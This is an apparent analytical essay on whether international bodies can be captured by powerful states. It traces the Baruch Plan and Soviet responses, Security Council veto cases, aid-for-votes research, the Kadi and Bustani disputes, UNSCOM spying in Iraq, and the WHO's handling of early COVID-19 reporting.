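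### What Baruch added

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented the proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, keeps most of the consultants' design. The authority would have the power to:

- own or manage all atomic activity that could endanger world security
- survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control
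- inspect and license all other atomic activity
- carry out research on atomic explosives, which nobody else could lawfully do
- develop peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Baruch insisted that the authority should lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it could not recognise misuse. That knowledge would have made the authority valuable to anyone who captured it, even though the plan gave it no army.

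Baruch's main additions concerned punishment. He listed five offences: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material fit for one, seizing the authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Individuals might also face punishment under the principles of the Nuremberg trials. He let the nations choose the penalties, but wanted them fixed in advance and as swift and certain as possible.

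Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto its decisions. Baruch said that no veto should protect a state that broke its atomic promises. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement or the veto, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, but Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide. He argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate would use up that time.

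Removing the veto may not have achieved much against a great power. Punishing the Soviet Union by force would have meant a major war, whatever the voting rules, and a country willing to fight that war would probably not have waited for a vote. The consultants had relied on the more modest protection of an early warning, which would give other countries time to respond alone or together. Removing the veto would have made more difference with smaller states, because a great power could no longer have shielded an ally that broke the rules. It would also have given sanctions a legal basis that every member had accepted beforehand. These were real gains, but they required the Soviet Union to give up its best legal protection.

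### The order of disarmament

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its atomic weapons only after the nations had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set the punishments. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty required, and see that the authority received the full know-how. Baruch gave no dates, and he made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, so Congress could have stopped it.

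Acheson's committee had already outlined how the United States might release its secrets in stages. During the negotiations, delegates would learn enough to judge whether the proposals could work, which might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Once the authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining science, then industrial methods when it was ready to run plants, and finally information on how to build the bomb. It would take control of mines first, then factories, then explosives. The committee stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or by any particular date.

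To the Soviet government, this meant that foreign geologists would map Soviet uranium while American factories kept making bombs. If the arrangement then collapsed, the Americans would still have their bombs. This met one of the consultants' criteria for a good plan, which was that if it failed, a nation such as the United States should still be relatively secure compared with any other.

The United States had a reasonable case for disarming only after inspections were in place. A country that destroys its weapons before anyone can check on its rivals has no remedy if they cheat. But a rival without the bomb faced the same problem, because it would have had to open its territory first and trust the Americans to disarm later.

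### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order in his reply on 19 June, proposing a convention to prohibit the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, noted in a telegram of 22 June that it would have required countries to destroy existing stocks. According to OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, governments would consider how to make sure everybody observed the convention only once it was in force. Gromyko refused any weakening of the veto, and later rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

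The Soviet plan would have disarmed the only country that had the bomb and left every country free to run its own mines and reactors. At least for some time, the only guarantee against a secret programme would have been each government's promise, and the Soviet Union already had one under way. The consultants had studied and rejected a stronger version of this arrangement that included inspectors.

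The Soviet position on international control shifted a little that autumn. The historian David Holloway traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020). On 12 October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, another of Stalin's closest associates, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day, at the UN General Assembly, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

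In November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet position. Stalin agreed, asking only that the permanent atomic inspection stay separate from the temporary inspection of other arms reductions. But the inspection bodies would belong to the Security Council system, so as long as the veto remained, the Soviet Union could have stopped the Council from punishing it for anything they found.

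### Who would have had the votes?

The Soviet delegates had good reason to expect to lose votes. The UN Atomic Energy Commission consisted of the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada. Besides the Soviet Union, the council members were the United States, Britain, France, China (still under its Nationalist government), Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland. Only Poland was a Soviet ally. Other delegations announced their governments' approval of Baruch's proposals within days of his speech, according to Smith's telegram.

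The Commission voted at the end of the year on its report, which included Baruch's proposals. Ten members were in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. In March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for another report.

Without a veto, Moscow would have been just as badly outnumbered in the Security Council, where ordinary decisions took seven votes out of eleven and the Soviet Union could count on two. It was also outnumbered in the General Assembly. Only six of the UN's 51 founding members belonged to the Soviet camp, including Ukraine and Byelorussia, which had their own seats although they were part of the Soviet Union. Twenty members were Latin American republics. Several of the larger governments on the American side also needed American loans or aid to recover from the war.

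If nine hostile countries had voted to punish the Soviet Union for hiding a bomb factory, that would not have been capture, because the authority would have been doing what its founders intended. But a hostile majority could also have used the rules to hold back Soviet industry, and done a good deal of harm without openly breaking the charter. The offence of "wilful interference" was so vague that a Soviet general might have committed it by turning a survey team away from a military district. The authority would also have kept redrawing the line between dangerous and safe work as the science changed, and it would have decided where to put its plants, which the consultants expected to generate about half of all atomic electricity.

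Control of staff was probably a more immediate risk than control of votes. Baruch wanted the authority to recruit people of proven competence, internationally as far as possible, but in 1946 almost everyone with practical experience of making fissionable material had worked on the American, British and Canadian wartime project. The consultants counted these people as part of the American monopoly. For its first years the authority would have had to depend heavily on them and on American money, since the United States was then paying about 40 per cent of the UN's regular budget. Many of these scientists believed in international control, but a Soviet official could hardly be expected to rely on that.

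The United States lost its majority in the General Assembly after dozens of former colonies joined the UN. It was often outvoted there, and in 1970 it began using its own veto in the Security Council. An atomic authority that decided by majority might eventually have acted against the country that designed it. The Soviet fear of American control was well founded in 1946, but whether that control would have lasted long enough to count as capture depends on how far the Americans could have entrenched themselves in the authority's staff before they lost the majority.

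### Einstein and the Soviet scientists

Albert Einstein thought an atomic authority would not be enough. He set out his view in the Atlantic Monthly in the autumn of 1945. Time reported that the broadcaster Raymond Swing had written up the article for him. In the article, which the New Zealand Herald reprinted as *Control of Atomic Bomb*, Einstein called for the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. He wanted the Soviet Union to write the first draft of the constitution, because the Americans and British had the secret of the bomb and needed to overcome Soviet distrust. Under his plan, smaller countries could join afterwards or stay out.

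Einstein asked himself whether he feared the tyranny of a world government and answered, "Of course I do," but he feared another war more. He thought every government was evil to some extent, but that atomic war, which might kill two-thirds of humanity, was a far greater evil. He also thought a world government would come in any case, either by agreement between countries or through a series of wars that would end with one power ruling the rest by force.

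Einstein was still making this case two years later. In an open letter of October 1947, reproduced in The Mahurangi Magazine's *To the General Assembly of the United Nations*, he called on the Assembly to lay the foundations of a real world government. He complained that the veto was paralysing the Security Council, and he thought the Soviet Union might still join. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) wrote that war had become more destructive since the first atomic bomb and that the world was no safer from it. The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) quotes him as wanting no member to be free to secede, and accepting that this could lead to civil war.

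Four leading Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov (the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences), Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe and Nikolai Semyonov, replied to Einstein in the Moscow magazine *New Times* in 1947. Their letter, reprinted in America in 1948 as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions*, presented world government as an instrument of capitalist power that would cost the Soviet Union its independence. Einstein answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948 that he found it strange for people who so firmly opposed anarchy in economic life to defend it between states. Scientists living under Stalin could not have published a different opinion, so the letter is good evidence of the official line but not of what the four men privately believed.

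The official line still had some merit. A world government in which members voted freely would have had a large non-communist majority, and a rule against secession would have prevented the Soviet Union from leaving. Einstein's proposal to let Moscow draft the constitution was a serious attempt to address that fear, and it was more generous than anything Baruch offered.

He paid less attention to the opposite danger. His world government could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority, and he gave Spain and Argentina as examples. He acknowledged that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union, but he didn't consider this a threat to world peace and did not ask the country to change. Stalin's government would therefore have been one of three founders of a body that had overwhelming military power and that members could not leave. Bryan Caplan's warning about movement towards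 world government applies far more directly to this scheme than to Baruch's authority, which would have let every country keep its conventional army.

Einstein's prediction about war has also held up badly so far. He thought great wars were inevitable as long as powerful sovereign states existed, but more than eighty years have passed without a war between nuclear powers on the scale he feared. Although some of that may be luck, it shows that a long and dangerous stand-off was also possible, which he left out when he weighed tyranny against war.

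### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

The Baruch Plan's failure has two common explanations. The first is that Soviet leaders refused because they feared an authority under American control, and that fairer voting rules might have won them over. The second is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have rejected any plan that kept him from having one.

The dates favour the second explanation. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, so the terms of the Baruch Plan cannot have been his reason for wanting one. If voting rules had been the main obstacle, Soviet negotiators would probably also have bargained over them, perhaps by offering to give up the veto in return for a guaranteed share of the staff or a higher majority for punishments. In the cables Holloway describes, they instead gave ground on inspection, after an adviser warned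 that their position looked bad. Two years later they were still being instructed that proposed production quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

Holloway reads the cables as evidence of careful diplomacy by Soviet leaders who did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, so they needed a coherent alternative to the American plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

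This evidence has gaps. Most of the cables date from the last three months of 1946, well after Gromyko had first rejected the plan, and they do not record how Stalin reached that decision. Gromyko gave his verdict from memory in old age, and it was published in a book by his son. Gromyko also said that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If Stalin believed this, he would have wanted a bomb whether or not he feared the voting rules of an international authority, so his distrust of the United States and his determination to have the bomb were hardly separate motives.

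Even so, the archival evidence supports the second explanation better. Nothing in it suggests that Stalin would have stopped his programme if Baruch had left the veto alone, and the programme succeeded in August 1949, sooner than Acheson's committee had thought likely. The fear of an American majority was reasonable and may well have been sincere, but it was probably not decisive. Baruch's attack on the veto gave Stalin a respectable reason for refusing, and it spared him from answering a plan that kept the veto but still required him to open his mines and laboratories.

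## The UN Security Council and the weapons inspectors

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the veto that Bernard Baruch wanted to set aside for atomic offences. The Council has more legal power over states than any other international body. It can order every UN member to stop trading with a country and can authorise a war. Weapons inspectorates depend on it because they have little power to punish anyone themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not secretly build nuclear weapons. The agency's inspectors report to its board, which can refer a state to the Security Council, and the Council decides whether to impose sanctions.

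### How the Council binds states

All UN members promise in Article 25 of the United Nations Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII (Articles 39 to 51) lets the Council compel states once it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define these terms, so the Council has wide discretion. It can then order members to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with the offender, and if it considers such measures inadequate, it can turn to armed force. A government cannot object that the matter is domestic, because the Charter's protection of domestic matters does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII.

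The founders also meant the Council to have troops. Article 43 obliges members to place forces at its disposal under special agreements, and Article 45 provides for air force contingents ready for immediate use. Governments never concluded any of these agreements. The Council has to authorise willing states to fight its wars and rely on national customs officers and banks to apply its sanctions. Anyone who captured the Council would therefore gain a great deal of legal authority but no army.

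The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot stand again immediately. A substantive decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but this rule does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and military force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself. The other members cannot take the veto away, because any amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members.

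### Nicaragua's case against the United States

In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and laying mines in Nicaraguan harbours. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can go to the Security Council if the loser does not comply, and the Council may decide on measures to give effect to the judgment. Nicaragua went to the Council, and in October 1986 eleven members voted for a resolution that called for full compliance, while Britain, France and Thailand abstained. The United States vetoed it. The American government argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, and that the United States had been helping El Salvador defend itself against rebels whom Nicaragua supplied. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it can only make recommendations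 on such matters.

The veto worked here as its designers had intended, by preventing a large majority from turning the Council against a great power. But the majority was only asking the United States to obey a court, which shows that the veto protects a permanent member from justified demands as well as abusive ones.

Events in 1950 suggest what a majority might do without the veto. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because Nationalist China still held the Chinese seat. When North Korea invaded South Korea that June, the Council called on members to help the South, and in July it recommended a joint command under the United States. After the Soviet delegate returned in August, the Council could do little more about the war. The majority did not abuse its power, since the invasion was real, but the Soviet absence allowed the United States and its partners to use the Council's authority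 in a war against a Soviet ally.

### Russia and the North Korea panel

A permanent member can also use the veto to shield itself and its allies from scrutiny. In 2009 the Council created a panel of eight experts to help monitor its sanctions on North Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. The panel analysed information for the Council's sanctions committee and reported on breaches, but it could not punish anyone, and the Council had to renew its mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel closed at the end of April.

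Russia had earlier supported the sanctions on North Korea. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) calls the veto that ended the UN monitoring panel arguably the third step in a systematic Russian effort to undermine them. According to PBS's *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea* (2024), Western governments accused Moscow of avoiding scrutiny while it bought North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Russia argued that the panel had come to serve Western interests and that the sanctions should have an end date.

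The Western explanation is more convincing because the panel was already looking into Russia's own conduct. Its experts inspected debris from a ballistic missile that hit the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 and concluded that the missile was North Korean. At a later Council meeting, the American delegate cited a Reuters report of their findings, according to the United Nations record.

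In April several delegations asked the General Assembly to consider continuing the panel's functions, according to a United Nations (2024) summary of the debate. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain, instead set up a substitute, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), in October 2024. The team relies on information from these governments and on open sources. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) covers North Koreans who work abroad in breach of a Council ban. Before publishing it, the team warned 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond.

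In a joint statement that appeared in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), the eleven governments estimate that there are between 35,600 and 101,280 North Korean workers abroad, nearly all in China and Russia. The workers earned an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and the North Korean government confiscated almost all of it. The eleven governments also asked the Security Council to restore the old panel.

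According to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026), North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report. It would probably have rejected a UN panel's findings as well. But other governments can dismiss a group of American allies as partisan more easily than they can dismiss experts appointed by the UN secretary-general. Russia's veto therefore weakened the monitoring without ending it.

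The veto's effect on North Korea's weapons is harder to judge. In April 2026 a British diplomat told the Council that North Korea had launched about 80 ballistic missiles since the veto, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia’s veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*. But North Korea had also launched many while the panel existed, so the launches do not show that the panel had been restraining it.

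### Why expiry dates matter

Russia ended the panel with a single veto because the panel needed a new resolution every year. It could not lift the sanctions this way, because they have no expiry date. Repealing them would take a resolution with nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and Britain used the same rule in the 1990s to keep the Council's open-ended trade sanctions on Iraq in place long after other members wanted to relax them.

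Diplomats designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran so that Russia and China could not veto the return of UN sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, they would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany made such a complaint in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief received only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China deny that this was lawful.

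These default rules matter as much as the veto when an actor might capture the body. A captor with a veto could keep any permanent power in force indefinitely. If the power expired every year, the captor would have to win a new majority each time. The drawback of expiry is that a hostile member can also end a useful measure by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did.

### Paying for votes

The permanent members need votes from at least four of the ten elected members to pass anything. A state that wants to use the Council therefore has a reason to buy support. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, looked for evidence of this in aid payments to developing countries. Their data on American aid cover 1946 to 2001 and contain 5,425 observations, each for one country in one year. Their data on UN development aid begin in 1960 and contain 4,041 observations.

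Countries on the Council differ from others in many ways, so Kuziemko and Werker compared each country with itself on and off the Council. They modelled the logarithm of a country's aid using its usual level, worldwide changes in that year, a regional trend and Council membership. For American aid, the coefficient on membership was 0.466. Since e to the power of 0.466 is about 1.59, a country on the Council received about 59 per cent more American aid than it otherwise would have. UN aid rose by 8 per cent, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

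A country might win a seat because its influence was growing, and receive more aid for the same reason. To test this, Kuziemko and Werker counted the New York Times articles each year that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council, and divided the years into three groups by amount of coverage. Governments start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they cannot time their terms to coincide with a crisis. Members received nearly 170 per cent more American aid and 53 per cent more UN aid in the years with the most coverage, and essentially nothing extra in the years with the least.

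The timing supports the same explanation. American aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the council. It rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back close to its old level. A typical developing country gained about 16 million dollars a year from the United States, or 45 million in an important year.

Kuziemko and Werker also examined aid from each of the five UN agencies that gave most. Only aid from UNICEF, the children's fund, rose by a statistically significant amount, 63 per cent in important years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. Because donors earmark some of UNICEF's money for particular projects, Kuziemko and Werker do not accuse the United States of spending other countries' contributions.

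The overall pattern is more certain than the exact sizes of the effects. The standard error on the 59 per cent figure is large enough that the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 150 per cent. The model also counts no aid as one dollar of aid, so a move from nothing to a modest grant looks enormous. When Kuziemko and Werker left out the years without aid, the effect in important years fell to about 40 per cent but remained statistically significant. In the same analysis, members received about 40 per cent less aid than usual in quiet years, which vote buying does not explain.

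The study did not test whether the money changed any votes. Nobody can observe how a government would have voted without the aid, and sponsors rarely call a vote that they expect to lose. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* uses data on actual Council votes from 1960 to 2015. It argues that the United States pays governments directly when the American public approves of them, and otherwise grants favours through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. A government can also lose aid for voting against American wishes, as Yemen did after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

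American governments have been fairly open about wanting support in return for aid. Since the 1980s Congress has required the State Department to report every year on how other countries vote at the UN, and many American politicians argue that taxpayers' money should go to friendly countries first. Most donors probably think the same way.

It is also unclear how much power an elected member's vote carries. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation by Barry O'Neill that uses only the voting rules and gives each permanent member 19.6 per cent of the power in the Council and each elected member less than 0.2 per cent. But it treats every order in which members might join a coalition as equally likely. When no permanent member objects, the elected members decide whether a resolution reaches nine votes.

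In 2003 the United States reportedly promised elected members of the Council rich rewards for supporting the invasion of Iraq, but it could not count on nine votes, France was threatening a veto, and the resolution never came to a vote. Even a state that bought enough votes would have trouble keeping control, because five of the ten elected members leave every year and it would have to pay their successors too. Aid can probably help a rich state win particular votes, but using it to gain lasting control of the Council would be expensive and unreliable.

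### The terrorist blacklist and Yassin Kadi

The Council can also act against individuals. In October 1999 it ordered states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. It later extended the order to people associated with al-Qaeda anywhere in the world. A committee of all fifteen Council members keeps the list and adds any name a government proposes, unless a member objects by the deadline. Every state must then freeze the person's assets and refuse them entry. For the first decade, nobody could leave the list unless all fifteen members agreed, so the United States could keep a name there indefinitely.

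The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, a few days after the United States had imposed its own sanctions on him. The US Treasury accused a charity he had founded of passing money to al-Qaeda, which he denied. The committee gave him no hearing and did not show him the evidence. American officials defended such secrecy by arguing that a suspect who is warned can empty his accounts within hours, and that disclosing the evidence could expose intelligence sources. The first argument justifies freezing the money without notice, but not refusing a hearing afterwards.

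The European Union applied the Council's order through a regulation, which Kadi challenged in the EU courts. A lower court dismissed his case in 2005. It held that reviewing the regulation would mean indirectly reviewing the Council's decision, which it could do only against the most basic norms of international law. The European Court of Justice overturned that ruling in September 2008. It held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a Council order, though it did not claim any power over the Council itself. Because Kadi had been given no chance to answer the case against him, the court annulled the regulation as it applied to him and gave the EU three months to correct the fault.

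The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons, considered his reply and put him back on the list. The EU's General Court annulled that decision too in 2010, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the accusations. The Security Council's committee had already removed his name in October 2012. Earlier in 2012, a federal judge in Washington had upheld the separate American sanctions under rules that let the government rely on classified evidence, but the Treasury lifted them in 2014.

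The litigation put pressure on the Council to change its procedure, and in December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson, an independent official who collects information from governments, talks to the person on the list and reports to the committee. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after a fixed period unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council, where a permanent member can still veto the removal. The office covers only the list for al-Qaeda and, since 2015, Islamic State. People on the Council's other sanctions lists have had weaker remedies.

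Kadi could win because European governments, rather than the Council, held his money, and European judges could order them to release it. If the Council had had its own bank or police, it could have ignored the judgment. Kadi would then have needed a remedy inside the organisation, and none existed when the committee listed him.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks whether its members comply with the treaty banning these weapons. Wasil and colleagues explain that it can send inspectors to any member state. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the members renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005.

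On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign. In March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the organisation's 41-member Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and eighteen abstained. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all members. The United States then called for a special session of all the states in the organisation. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani at once, 7 voted against, 43 abstained and 2 were absent. Abstentions did not count in this vote, so the 48 were far more than the two-thirds required, although they were fewer than half of the 100 states.

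Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Its *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, records both sides' arguments. The American government accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, negligence and destroying staff morale. The OPCW added that some members had doubts about him in 2000 and renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. Bustani answered that the members had had a year to find one, and that they found a successor within two months of dismissing him.

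Bustani also claimed that the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, had threatened to withhold its contribution if he stayed. The tribunal recorded this claim without ruling on it, but found that the member states had felt bound to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States. Bustani has since said that the Americans wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there and complicated the case for war. American officials insist that the reason was his management. The judgment does not mention Iraq. Both explanations could be true, since a government can have real complaints about an official and also find him inconvenient.

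The Administrative Tribunal found that the members had called the special session properly but had dismissed Bustani unlawfully. It called the official reasons "extremely vague". It reasoned that an organisation's officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if members could dismiss its head whenever they liked. Only grave misconduct might justify dismissal, and only after a fair hearing before an impartial body, which Bustani never had. The tribunal awarded him his salary up to May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him on his departure, and 50,000 euros in moral damages. He had asked for a million, which he intended to give to the organisation's programme for developing countries.

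The judgment did little to discourage a repeat. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and his successor had already been in office for about a year. The OPCW paid the damages, so all its members shared the cost, while the United States had achieved its aim. One dismissal is not lasting control, so this case falls short of capture. But every later head of an inspectorate knows that a large contributor can end an appointment in two months, and may be more careful not to offend one.

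### Eavesdropping in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them. UNSCOM had little money and few permanent staff. Governments lent it inspectors and paid their salaries, and the United States also supplied photographs from spy planes.

Iraqi officials hid weapons and documents and moved them before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM began listening to the Iraqi security forces' radio traffic, which required help from national intelligence agencies. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American agencies had used the operation to collect intelligence for themselves. In March the Post reported that American technicians had also hidden their own listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from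 UNSCOM's cameras, and had intercepted Iraqi military messages for nearly three years without telling the commission's leaders.

American officials said they had been supporting UNSCOM's work. They pointed out that the units that protected Saddam Hussein also hid his weapons, so anybody tracking the weapons would learn about his security as well. This is a reasonable defence of the eavesdropping UNSCOM had requested, but it does not explain why the Americans hid equipment from the commission.

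By December 1998 the United States was openly seeking Saddam's removal. That month, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating, American and British forces bombed the country for four days. They hit sites belonging to his security services, and press reports suggested that the planners had used information from the inspections.

The spying damaged the inspections. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of being spies, and the reports gave other governments a reason to believe it. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, but Iraq did not readmit weapons inspectors under the Council's mandate until November 2002. The new commission's inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. These changes made it harder for a government to influence the inspectors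 by supplying staff and money. However, the commission still had to recruit people with experience of weapons programmes, and most such people had worked for one of a few governments.

### A democracy in the leading role

The United States was a democracy throughout these events, but a rich dictatorship could use the same methods. Any government that pays a large part of an international body's budget can threaten to stop paying, and any government that lends it inspectors can include spies among them.

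The cases are a poor guide to how far a totalitarian government would go. American newspapers exposed the eavesdropping, and a former American inspector, Scott Ritter, publicly criticised his own government. Reporters in a totalitarian state could not have published the story, and an official who spoke to them would have risked prison or death. But much of American influence came from alliances with governments that broadly trusted the United States. A totalitarian state might have had to rely more on money and fear, and other countries might have resisted it sooner.

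The Council's own history is more direct evidence that a totalitarian government can hold a veto for years without capturing the body, as long as most other members remain independent of it. Under Stalin, the Soviet Union held a permanent seat from 1946 until his death in 1953. It used its veto dozens of times to block decisions, but it never had the majority it needed to direct the Council. Communist China took over the Chinese seat in 1971, while Mao still ruled, and did not control the Council either.

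The greater danger is that a totalitarian government might come to power in the United States, already the leading state. Permanent seats belong to states, whoever governs them. Article 23 of the Charter still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, although Beijing has held the Chinese seat since 1971 and Russia has held the Soviet one since 1991. A dictatorship in the United States would inherit the country's veto, its share of the inspectorates' budgets and many officials' habit of cooperating with Washington. The other members could not expel the United States, because the General Assembly can expel a state only on the Council's recommendation, and the new rulers could veto that.

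## The World Health Organization and pandemic rules

Almost every country has a legal duty to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, but the WHO cannot punish a country that hides one. It has no right to send inspectors into a country without its consent, and no procedure for referring offenders to the Security Council. Its critics nevertheless accuse it of falling under Chinese control during COVID-19 and of seeking the power to lock down countries.

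### What the Health Regulations require

The duty to report comes from the International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members rewrote in 2005. Two years earlier, SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, had spread from China to more than two dozen countries after Chinese officials kept it quiet for months. The old rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require China to report SARS. The 2005 rules cover any event that might spread disease across borders.

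Officials who discover such an event must assess whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must then keep sending what it knows, including laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths where possible.

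The WHO can also act on unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or local newspapers. It asks the government to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to reply and share the information it has. The WHO must also offer to help assess the danger, but its experts can visit only if the government agrees. If the government refuses help, the WHO can share what it has learned with other states. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) makes a small change to this rule by replacing "may" with "should", so the WHO is now expected to tell other states if the risk is large enough.

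The WHO's director-general decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". He or she must first consult the affected country and a committee of experts, at least one of them nominated by that country, but neither the country nor the committee can veto the decision.

After declaring an emergency, the director-general must issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or avoiding border closures. These lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them, and the Regulations define them as "non-binding advice". A government may impose stricter measures than the WHO recommends. If these measures seriously disrupt international traffic, the government must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours, and the WHO may ask it to reconsider.

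States are therefore legally bound to report to the WHO but not to follow its advice, and the WHO cannot force them to do either. A dispute between two states goes to negotiation, and to arbitration only if both agree. The WHO's constitution lets its members suspend a state's voting rights in exceptional circumstances, but they have never done so over a breach of the Regulations.

In practice, the penalties come from other governments, and they often fall on countries that follow WHO rules. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. Such bans give health ministers good reason to delay the next report.

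### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, a Chinese city of 11 million people, sent hospitals an internal notice about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notice leaked, and the next day the commission announced 27 cases on its website, where the WHO's China office found the announcement. China had not notified the WHO, although the WHO's public account suggested for months that it had.

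The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January. The government replied on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow, and reported 44 cases. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the disease. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, but the government released it only after a scientist in Shanghai published it without permission on 11 January. Official figures showed no new cases in Wuhan for most of the first half of January.

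The WHO could demand a prompt reply and the public health information China had. It had no clear right to the genome or to virus samples, and it could not send anyone to Wuhan uninvited. In June 2020 the Associated Press published extracts from recordings of internal WHO meetings from that January. In them, officials complained about how little they knew, and one said that China was giving them information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television.

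In public, the WHO was much kinder to China. On 14 January it announced on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence that the virus passed between people. The same day, one of its experts told reporters that limited transmission was possible. China's health minister also told provincial officials in private that day that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents the Associated Press obtained. China confirmed transmission between people on 20 January.

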